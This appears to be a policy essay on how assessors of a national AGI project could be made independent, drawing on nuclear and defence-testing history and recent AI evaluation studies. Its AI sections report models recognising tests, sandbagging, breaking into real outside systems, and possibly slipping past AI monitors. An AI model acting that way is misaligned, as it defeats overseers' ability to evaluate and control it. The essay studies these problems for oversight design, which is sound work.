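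The protections also have a drawback. An assessor whom nobody can dismiss, defund or overrule could be wrong, or could delay a project for reasons unrelated to safety, and a country that really was in a dangerous race would then have no quick remedy.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once made a single agency responsible for both promoting a dangerous technology and judging its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's work in 1947. A 1954 law then required it to both encourage a civilian nuclear power industry and protect the public from that industry's reactors.

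The commission saw the conflict and in 1961 moved its regulatory staff under a separate director. But that director and the officials promoting reactors reported to the same five commissioners. The division that developed reactors also controlled most of the money for safety research until 1973, so the regulators depended on it for much of their evidence.

The commission's handling of one accident study shows how little this separation could achieve. In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which the commission funded, estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people. Reactors then grew much bigger, and in 1964, as a law limiting the industry's liability for accidents came up for renewal, the commission had Brookhaven redo the study, which now put the worst case at about 45,000 deaths. J. Samuel Walker, a historian at the agency that later took over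 nuclear regulation, describes the commission's response in *Containing the Atom* (1992). After consulting the industry, officials decided not to publish the new study. The chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told Congress's atomic energy committee in 1965 that the damage could be substantially greater than the 1957 estimate, but gave no figures. The commission released the working papers in 1973, under threat of a freedom of information lawsuit.

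Officials had a reasonable argument for withholding the estimated death toll. The worst case assumed that every safety system failed, and nobody could yet calculate the odds of that with confidence. A death toll without a probability might have frightened people needlessly. But the commission could have published the estimate and explained its limits, as it had in 1957. The Brookhaven scientists did not control what happened to their finding, so it could be withheld without dismissing them or refusing them data.

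Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors, and another agency took over reactor development and the weapons programme. But after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that some of the old agency's promotional philosophy still influenced the regulators, many of whom had come from there.

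The split also left out secret work on nuclear weapons. The weapons builders continued to regulate the safety of their own plants, which resemble a classified AGI project more closely than a commercial power station does. Congress did not create the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee those plants until 1988, fourteen years after the split, and the Board's role was only advisory.

### The case against complete separation

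In *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, considered whether regulators should assess risks themselves. The report dealt mainly with chemicals that might cause cancer. Some critics thought regulators bent the science to fit rules they already wanted, and proposed that a separate body assess the risks.

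The committee distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how serious a harm is, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. Management includes value judgments, such as how much danger is worth accepting for a given benefit. The committee wanted agencies to keep the two clearly distinct, so that nobody could present a political choice as a scientific result.

But the committee advised against moving the assessors into a separate organisation. It warned that separation would inhibit communication, so assessors might answer questions that regulators were not asking, and regulators might misunderstand how uncertain the answers were. Separation also could not remove policy from the science, because when data run out, an assessor has to choose between plausible assumptions, for example about whether a chemical that causes tumours in mice at high doses is dangerous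 to people at low ones. The committee preferred to have agencies write down their rules for such choices in advance, put each assessment in writing before deciding what to do, and send important assessments to outside scientists for review.

Hastings-Woodhouse rejects part of this advice for an AGI project because the stakes are high and fear of foreign rivals is likely to distort judgment. The separate risk monitoring team in that design would meet weekly with the safety and compliance teams to share information.

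The warning about communication probably applies even more to AI than to chemicals, because a model can change from week to week and the people who trained it often know things about its behaviour that they haven't written down. But the committee was discussing whether to separate assessors from regulators, neither of whom made the chemicals. An AGI project would be both manufacturer and regulator, so the 1983 advice is a weak argument for keeping its assessors under its own director. The advice on assumptions applies more easily. For instance, a project could decide before testing whether to presume that a model is unsafe if it recognises when it is being tested, until someone shows otherwise.

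### Who can dismiss an assessor

For most of the past century, Congress could bar the president from dismissing some senior officials except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission, which polices business practices, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). It would have been the natural model for an AGI project's safety board.

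That option is now largely unavailable. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 case and allowed the president to dismiss the commission's members at will. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, who must be able to remove anyone exercising it on the president's behalf. Otherwise, he argued, voters would not know whom to blame. He added that officials the law shields from the president often come to depend more on Congress.

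The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies without cause. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is likely to be one of them, and Trump had already dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the justices ruled against Trump's dismissal of one of its governors. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the central bank's unusual history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes it more narrowly, as a ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. Neither reading gives an AI safety board,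 which has no such history, much reason to expect protection.

The Supreme Court left more room for bodies without executive power. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and contrasted the power to bring lawsuits for the government with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An assessor who only examined models and reported to Congress might therefore keep some legal protection against the president, but one who could block a deployment probably could not. Congress can't avoid this by giving the veto to an official of its own, because *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) bars it from assigning executive duties to someone it can remove.

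Removal at will is a serious problem for the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed in 2025. Its technical experts would have legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse the training and internal use of large new models. Because they would have that much power, they would now probably be removable at will.

#### Lower-ranking assessors

Most assessors would be less senior. *Slaughter's Silence* (Bednar, 2026) explains that courts distinguish between principal officers, who exercise significant legal authority without another officer's supervision, inferior officers, who exercise it under supervision, and employees, who have lesser responsibilities. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that Congress may limit the dismissal of inferior officers appointed by department heads. The 2026 ruling did not overturn that case, but it referred broadly to the president's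 "subordinates". The administration argues that the president can also dismiss many lower-ranking officials at will.

By early December 2026, the administration had lost several cases in the lower courts. In the first such ruling after *Slaughter*, a federal judge upheld the legal protection of Mary Comans, the dismissed finance chief of the federal disaster agency (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, 2026). In October another judge, Jesse Furman, found that dismissals resting only on the president's constitutional powers broke civil service law (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026). More cases are under way, including one by a dismissed immigration judge that a court has allowed to proceed (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*, 2026). The Supreme Court has not yet settled the question.

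Even a valid protection may come too late. Comans waited about seventeen months for her ruling. Federal employees normally have to appeal first to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The president can now dismiss the board's members, and Baker and colleagues report that the two who remain have declined to hear cases from anyone an agency can describe as an inferior officer.

Fear of dismissal can also silence people who keep their jobs. In a recent survey that Bednar cites, 22.5% of federal employees felt confident they could report a suspected violation without retaliation. In 2024 the figure was 72%, though the question was worded differently.

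Leaders of a classified project can revoke an assessor's clearance, so they may not need to dismiss the assessor. Under *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the civil service appeals board cannot review whether the revocation was justified. The CIA's director also has a special power to dismiss staff whenever the director considers it in the national interest. To give an AGI project's assessors ordinary employment protections, Congress would have to write them into the law governing the project, and that law would also have to address clearances.

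#### Making approval compulsory

Congress can still control how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service lists several options, including Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members present for a vote, and a supermajority.

A case about Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, shows that such a rule can remain in force after the people who apply it are dismissed. Congress had required a separate seven-member board to approve any dismissal of the broadcaster's head. In January 2025, Trump dismissed six of the seven members, leaving too few to vote. Officials then tried to remove the head, Michael Abramowitz, without the board's approval. In *Abramowitz v. Lake* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking the removal and found the approval rule constitutional.

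An AGI project could use a similar rule, under which it would need a board's vote before deploying a model. Dismissing the board would then stop the deployment, whereas dismissing a board that could only veto deployment would remove an obstacle to it. The president could still try to get around the rule by nominating more compliant members, if the Senate agreed, or by arguing that Congress was interfering with the command of the armed forces. But either course would take time and require more people to know about the dispute.

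### A test case

The safeguards are easier to compare using a hypothetical decision. Suppose a national AGI project plans to deploy a new model internally in two weeks. The model will write code and run experiments for its successor. It has passed every required test, but one team has evidence that it behaves better when it recognises a test. It works around restrictions more often in runs where it shows no sign of suspecting one. According to intelligence reports, a rival is about three months behind. The project's director wants the head of assessment to sign a finding that the risk is acceptable.

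An honest assessor could find this difficult. The tests that the model recognises may state the rules more clearly, in which case the team has found a fault in its tests rather than a model hiding its behaviour. Checking might take longer than two weeks and use up part of the lead, though the estimate of that lead could also be wrong.

The director could get a signature in several ways without asking anyone to lie. The director could limit the finding to the required tests, all of which the model passed, or put the team's evidence in an annex in a compartment that the president's advisers cannot open. The director could also move the team to the next model, where its experience would be useful, and ask the head of assessment to sign based on the remaining evidence.

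## What an assessor must be able to see and test

The head of assessment in this example knows about the troubling runs only because a team with close access to the model found them. An assessor who saw only the test scores would have concluded that the model passed every test.

A safety assessment of a frontier model has four main parts, each of which requires different access: tests of dangerous capabilities, evidence about the model's aims and honesty, checks on the safeguards around it, and a safety case that combines these into one argument.

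### Dangerous capabilities

In a capability test, assessors give the model a dangerous task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and record how far it gets. Companies train their released models to refuse such requests, so a refusal shows little about ability. Someone who stole the weights could also remove the refusals with a little more training. Assessors therefore need a version without refusal training or filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 for hacking ability that year with the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's public models disabled.

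Assessors also need a lot of computing power. If a model succeeds at a task on 2% of independent attempts, an assessor who has only enough computing power for five attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about an 87% chance.

Some tests are no longer informative because models get nearly full marks. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Assessors must then rely more on records of what the model does in real work, which only its builder has.

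### Aims and honesty

A model's aims are harder to test than its abilities, because a model with bad aims may have reason to hide them. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) shows how much access can matter. Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue high scores from the automated system that graded it, even when it had information that the system's preferences were mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

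Investigators who have the weights can examine the model's internal workings or retrain it to see what changes. Training data can show which behaviour the builders rewarded, perhaps by accident. But the experiment probably overstates how well both methods work. The researchers had planted the objective partly by training the model on documents about the grading system's flaws, so the data contained clues that might be missing if an aim arose by accident.

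Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and an assessor who can read all of it may catch a plan to deceive. But this written reasoning is becoming less informative as models improve.

Staff can explain oddities that nobody wrote down. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided internal documents and written answers, and let METR interview employees. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

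### Safeguards

An assessor has to attack safeguards to check them. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 probing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. An assessor who had only read a description of the system would probably have missed them.

An assessor needs records because a safeguard can fail without anyone noticing. The blogger's commentary describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's use of a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests or answers, as part of its protections against chemical and biological misuse. When Anthropic later discovered the gap, it lowered its confidence in those protections for the months affected. An assessor could not have found the gap from the written policy, but might have found it from logs of what the classifier had screened.

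If a builder uses a model only internally, the assessor also needs to know who is using it, since when and with what permissions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how staff used them.

Someone must also tell the assessors when there is something to assess. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a national project's technical teams report at regular intervals (such as every quarter), whenever effective compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list. The level that triggers a report should be well below the level that triggers a pause, so the assessors have time to work.

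### The safety case

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains a detailed example of a safety case. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic also claims that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from more limited kinds of misalignment.

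Anthropic combines four arguments to conclude that unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". The arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way these models were trained, and Anthropic's own alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only a conclusion of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Combining arguments in this way works only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose two checks would each miss a misaligned model one time in five. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss it one time in 25. If both fail because the model recognises tests, the chance of missing it remains one in five. Anthropic lists undetected test recognition among the limitations of its case.

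An outsider can judge from the text of a safety case alone whether its conclusion follows from its claims. Checking whether the claims are true also requires the data behind them and time with the people who produced that data.

### Why passing a test may mean little

Models can often tell tests from real use. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

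A model's ability to recognise tests can distort results. Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert misbehaviour, such as hiding relevant information from its users. The rate of covert misbehaviour across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced misbehaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and these figures can't show how much.

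Anthropic reported something similar in its 2025 system card (a document describing a model's tests and results) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated behaviour tests, the model said it suspected it was being tested. In an experiment that required access to the model's internals, researchers suppressed patterns associated with that suspicion, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

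In the British tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from the newer models recognising that they were being evaluated, so even expert organisations can disagree about whether it shows that a model is safer.

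A model may also behave worse if it believes that nothing is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. A bad test result can therefore be misleading too, though a project's leaders are much more likely to point this out than to question a good result.

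Some models can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. During OpenAI's joint work with Apollo Research, a testing organisation, o3 found a document suggesting that a model scoring above 50% on a chemistry test would not be deployed. It reasoned that it should answer some questions wrongly. A developer that relied on the score alone would have underestimated the model's knowledge of chemistry.

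*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor and colleagues, tested ways of detecting sandbagging. One team built five models, training some of them to underperform, and a second team could not reliably identify which. Further training on even a single correct demonstration brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. That matters less to an assessor who wants to know what a model can do, because the retrained model's score is the useful one. Assessors therefore have good reason to insist on permission to retrain the model, which a project could easily refuse as a security risk.

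In the test case, assessors could first state the rules equally clearly in every test. If the model still worked around restrictions more often when it showed no suspicion of being tested, they could suppress its recognition of tests and repeat the runs, or look at records of any trial use by staff. Assessors can't do any of this if they only have a list of scores, and some of it might take longer than two weeks.

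### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how much an assessor's view can change with access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made only minor changes after the company's comments, and none altered their conclusions.

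The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on what the models could not yet do, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Reassurance based on what a model cannot do may not hold for the next model. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They concluded from examples that appeared only in the internal version that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

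METR had much more access for a second project, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that they did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. One useful record was the date each model became available to most employees, because it put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones.

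Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier rate. METR's main analysis of test scores gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

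Interviews and surveys were a weak substitute for these measurements. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for a training run.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential details that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing what it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see that the test scores alone are consistent with a wide range of answers, but they cannot check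 what led METR to favour a doubling.

The private material also affected METR's view of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Using private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it sounded firmer than Anthropic's own analysis supported. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

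### When all the evidence is secret

In a classified project, the government could withhold everything that Anthropic withheld, as well as the assessor's conclusions and the fact that a review took place. METR's agreement allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. A cleared assessor who disclosed the same things could go to prison. Like Anthropic, the government would keep details secret because they might help a rival.

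The full evidence would therefore have to reach someone outside the project who could understand it. A president or congressional committee that received only the conclusion would be in the position of METR's public readers, but could not wait for a release and ask other researchers to test the model. They might also receive a summary like Anthropic's public report, accurate in each sentence but more confident than the analysis behind it. An assessor with the right to read both the summary and the analysis could tell them how the two differed.

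Assessors can also lose access that depends on the builder's goodwill. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. METR noted that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies. For a national project, Congress could list in law what assessors may see, including weights, training data and logs of internal use, and require the project to record each refusal and the reason for it.

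Secrecy may have one advantage here. Anthropic had to worry that outsiders might carry its methods to competitors. A national project could put its assessors under the same secrecy rules as its engineers, so it would have less excuse for hiding anything from them. It might still withhold information, as the Bay of Pigs planners did.

### Too few cleared specialists

Few people can do this work, and fewer could do it inside a classified project. Top-secret investigations took roughly eight months on average in late 2024, so a project could not wait for a worrying result before starting to clear assessors. Clearances also normally require American citizenship. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, counted researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 for its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. Among the top fifth working at American institutions, 37% had earned their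 first degree in the United States and 38% in China. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, but the figures suggest that the rule would exclude many of the best candidates.

The project would also be trying to hire the people who could assess it. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. If a government had brought all frontier development into one project, an assessor who later wanted to build frontier models might have nowhere else to do it.

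Much of the skill lies in designing tests, which uncleared researchers can do on commercial models. Cleared staff could then run those tests on the classified model. The government could also clear a reserve of specialists before it needed them. The reserve need not be large, since METR's eleven-week assessment took only about half a year of one person's work.

This would work better for routine testing than for surprises. When a model does something that no one designed a test for, the people interpreting it need both the skill and the clearance. A reserve of such people would help only if they kept working on current models, so the government would have to pay them for that practice as well as for being on call.

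### Using the project's own models as testers

Assessors increasingly need AI to review what other AI has done. After finding its first break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. One person spending a minute on each would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work.

A developer's model may help to assess itself or another model from the same developer. Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. Even METR, an outside assessor, accepted free use of Anthropic's models for its November project, mostly to analyse data. If a model were hiding dangerous aims, a copy of it or a successor trained in the same way might deliberately ignore the evidence, or miss it because it shares the original's blind spots.

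Ordinary mistakes are a more immediate problem. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent to go through about 141,000 transcripts, and it missed a set in which Claude had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth break-in in the missing set. The larger search, which also used Claude, found no further cases of similar severity. The episode is evidence against relying on a single automated search. It is also evidence for outside review, because preparing for METR's work exposed the error.

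One remedy is to use an older or weaker model that people have better reason to trust. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues studied this in *AI Control* (2023), using a weaker model to flag suspicious code from a stronger one and having people inspect a limited number of cases. A national project could keep trusted models that predate it, or run other developers' models on its own secure computers. But models from different developers may share weaknesses, and a weak monitor may not understand what a much stronger model is doing.

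Assessors can also measure how well an AI reviewer works. They could hide examples of known misconduct among ordinary transcripts and count how many it finds, as long as the examples are realistic enough that it doesn't recognise the test. People could also read a random sample of the transcripts it cleared. If a sample of 3,000 contained no misconduct, the assessors could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of all the cleared transcripts did. But if the reviewer had cleared 9 million transcripts, almost 9,000 could still contain misconduct, and a single serious case could be enough to cause a disaster. Random checks are therefore a good way to catch a careless reviewer, but they could easily miss one that deliberately cleared a few bad transcripts.

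## Evaluation teams that report outside the project

One way to protect an assessment is to have the assessors work inside the project's security boundary but report to someone other than the project's director, such as a cabinet secretary, the president or a board created by Congress. The assessors would be permanent technical staff with clearances and daily access to the models.

An evaluation team that works inside the project but reports outside it would see more than a visiting reviewer and would know which engineer to ask about an odd result. But its members would eat with those engineers, depend on the project for computers and office space, and perhaps come to want the project to succeed.

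### A team to estimate the odds of catastrophe

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a risk monitoring team of this kind. The team would report on each model before the main training run, after that run but before the further training that shapes the model's behaviour, before internal deployment, and whenever the project wanted to give the model more data, computing or access to other systems. In each report, the team would estimate the probability of every serious harm that could follow from going ahead, such as losing control of the model, and the total risk of catastrophe. It would also forecast how that total risk might change several steps later.

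The project's board would decide whether a model could pass a checkpoint, and approval would require a supermajority. Technical staff would have to tell the team, as well as the project's leaders, about any dangerous capability they found. However, the team's written description places it within the project and does not specify who receives its estimates or who can dismiss its members. If the estimates reached the board only through the project's director, the team would be an ordinary internal office.

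The estimates would also be hard to check. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody has a well-established method for forecasting AI catastrophes. Suppose the true risk at each checkpoint is 1% and the team estimates 0.1%. After 20 checkpoints there is still about an 82% chance that no catastrophe has happened, so the team would probably have a clean record despite understating the risk tenfold. A director who wanted a lower estimate could argue for one, and the team could not use past results to defend its own.

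The team could give the board better evidence of its judgment by making forecasts that can soon be checked, such as whether the next model will pass a particular hacking test, and letting the board score them. A bad score would be a reason to distrust the team, though a good one would not prove that it was right about catastrophe.

### The yearly nuclear stockpile assessment

The United States already has a classified process in which technical staff inside a secret programme report to people outside it. The country has not conducted a full nuclear test since September 1992. Instead, the heads of its weapons laboratories judge every year whether the warheads are still safe and would work, and the president receives their reports in their own words.

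Under the U.S. Code, the heads of the three laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) each assess the weapon types for which they are directly responsible. The commander of Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces, does the same from the military side. Los Alamos says its share takes more than 1,000 staff nearly 14 months. They produce a classified assessment of about 100 pages, which the laboratory's director draws on to write a letter.

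Every laboratory must have at least one "red team" to challenge the assessment, and each team must include experts from both of the other laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore have competed to design warheads since the 1950s, so an expert from one has professional reasons to look hard for faults in the other's work.

The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that oversees the laboratories, can go further and appoint a "dual validation team" for a warhead. Its members come from the laboratory that does not have lead responsibility for the weapon. They can see all the data from past underground tests, and they do their own calculations and experiments. The law allows these teams but does not require them.

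By 1 December the laboratory heads and the commander send their reports to the energy or defence secretary and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the two departments' work on warheads. In each report they must state whether the country needs an underground test to resolve any problem, and identify anything that made the assessment less accurate. By 1 February the two secretaries must give the president every report "without change", though they can attach comments. The president then has until 15 March to forward everything to Congress. If the president misses that date, the laboratory heads and the commander must brief the defence committees on their reports by 30 March.

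An AGI project would benefit from copying this last rule. The easiest way for a leader to suppress a report is to take no action on it, but under this rule, inaction brings the people who wrote it before Congress about two weeks later.

The law protects the laboratory director's report better than it protects the red team's. The red team submits its findings to the director of the laboratory it has just criticised, who is required to pass on only a "concise summary". A director who disagreed with the red team could keep the summary of its doubts accurate but very brief. Sending the red team's full text along with the director's letter would fix this.

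#### Whether the letters carry bad news

The public cannot tell how often the letters have contained unwelcome findings, because the law requires them to be in classified form only. Administrations have disclosed mostly reassuring findings, with the laboratories seeing no technical need to resume testing year after year. Most presidents since 1992 have wanted to hear that, though one eager to resume testing would not, so the disclosed record is a weak test of how the laboratories handle unwelcome findings.

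Some indirect evidence is more encouraging. In 2014 the Nuclear Weapons Council decided to replace the ageing conventional explosive in the W88, a submarine missile warhead. Bad news about a weapon's condition therefore does reach people who can act on it, although the public record does not show whether it came through the letters. Laboratory directors have also been blunt in public. In October 1999, when President Bill Clinton wanted the Senate to approve a treaty banning nuclear tests, Sandia's director, Paul Robinson, told senators that giving up tests meant living with uncertainty. The Senate rejected the treaty a few days later.

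But laboratory directors have an easier job than an AGI project's assessors would. A laboratory can benefit from reporting an ageing part because it may receive money to replace it, whereas bad news about an AGI model could stop the work that pays everyone's salary. Warheads also change slowly, while a yearly letter to the president about an AI model would soon be out of date. Assessors would have to report in response to events, as they do at Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints.

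A single national project would also have no rival laboratory to supply a red team. The government could keep two separate development groups partly for this purpose, but this would duplicate work and lead to the internal racing that Forethought warns about.

### The Pentagon's test office

The Defense Department's weapons testers have faced more difficulty than the stockpile assessors. Congress created their office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) traces it to scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failing its tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the office. In 1986 Congress also made it responsible for live-fire testing, after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle's performance, according to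 Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

The armed services still run most of the tests. The office approves their plans for testing major weapons, can send observers, and then gives its own opinion on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is fit for combat.

The director has strong powers on paper. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section, the director can see any Defense Department records the director considers necessary, and can speak to the defence secretary without anyone's permission. The office is independent of the officials who buy weapons. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the director at will, but must tell both houses of Congress why. The post never had protection from dismissal, so the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on such protection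 does not weaken it.

The U.S. Code's *Test and Evaluation* chapter bars the Pentagon from making a final decision to put a major weapon into full production until the director has reported on it and the defence committees in Congress have received the report. The defence secretary can add comments, but the committees must get the report in "precisely the same form" as the secretary did. The Pentagon can still buy a weapon that the director has called ineffective, but only after Congress has had a chance to object.

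This rule has a large gap, because it does not apply to "low-rate initial production", the early batches that a manufacturer builds while testing continues. The Pentagon did not approve full production of the F-35 fighter until March 2024, years behind schedule, because the required tests had taken so long. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered roughly 1,000 of them. The law also lets the Pentagon send a weapon into operational use before the report is ready, but the director must then report as soon as practicable.

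An AGI project could exploit the same kind of gap by calling almost any use of a model a trial.

### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), immediately put all of the office's senior civilian leaders on leave and brought in a Navy testing official to run the office. It also ended contractor support within seven days, including that of the research institute that managed the office's test data.

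Officials said at the time that the office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) instead gives 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. On either count, most of the civilians lost their jobs.

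Hegseth's stated reason was efficiency. An internal review had found functions that were redundant or not required by law, and the Department of Defense expected to save more than $300 million a year. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* reported that the department also argued the change returned the office to its "statutory intent" as an oversight body and placed more trust in the armed services. This is a serious argument, since the services do most of the testing and a second opinion takes time. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, a former senior defence official said that the cut was unlikely to make equipment less safe and that a change in testing standards would be more worrying.

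Critics suspected another motive. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, pointed to Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defence system. He expects parts of it to do badly in realistic tests. No public evidence shows that Hegseth was punishing the office for a particular finding.

#### What the auditors found

A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the number of weapons programmes under the testing office's oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. The cuts do not explain the whole drop. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the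 testing office decided that others no longer needed its attention.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, often in fields they did not know well. Military Times reports that electronic warfare was one of the gaps. The loss of contractor support disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the office had less space secure enough for classified work. It had also lost the senior deputies whose rank, roughly equal to a two-star general's, had helped get the services to listen to it.

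The office had partly recovered by January 2026, when it had 45 authorised civilian posts, and its cyber and space teams had recovered more than most. Military Times also notes that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. However, a year is too short for defects that testers missed to show up in many weapons. The shorter list and the missing data also do not depend on the opinions of staff, whose colleagues have just lost their jobs and who therefore have an interest in saying that the work is suffering.

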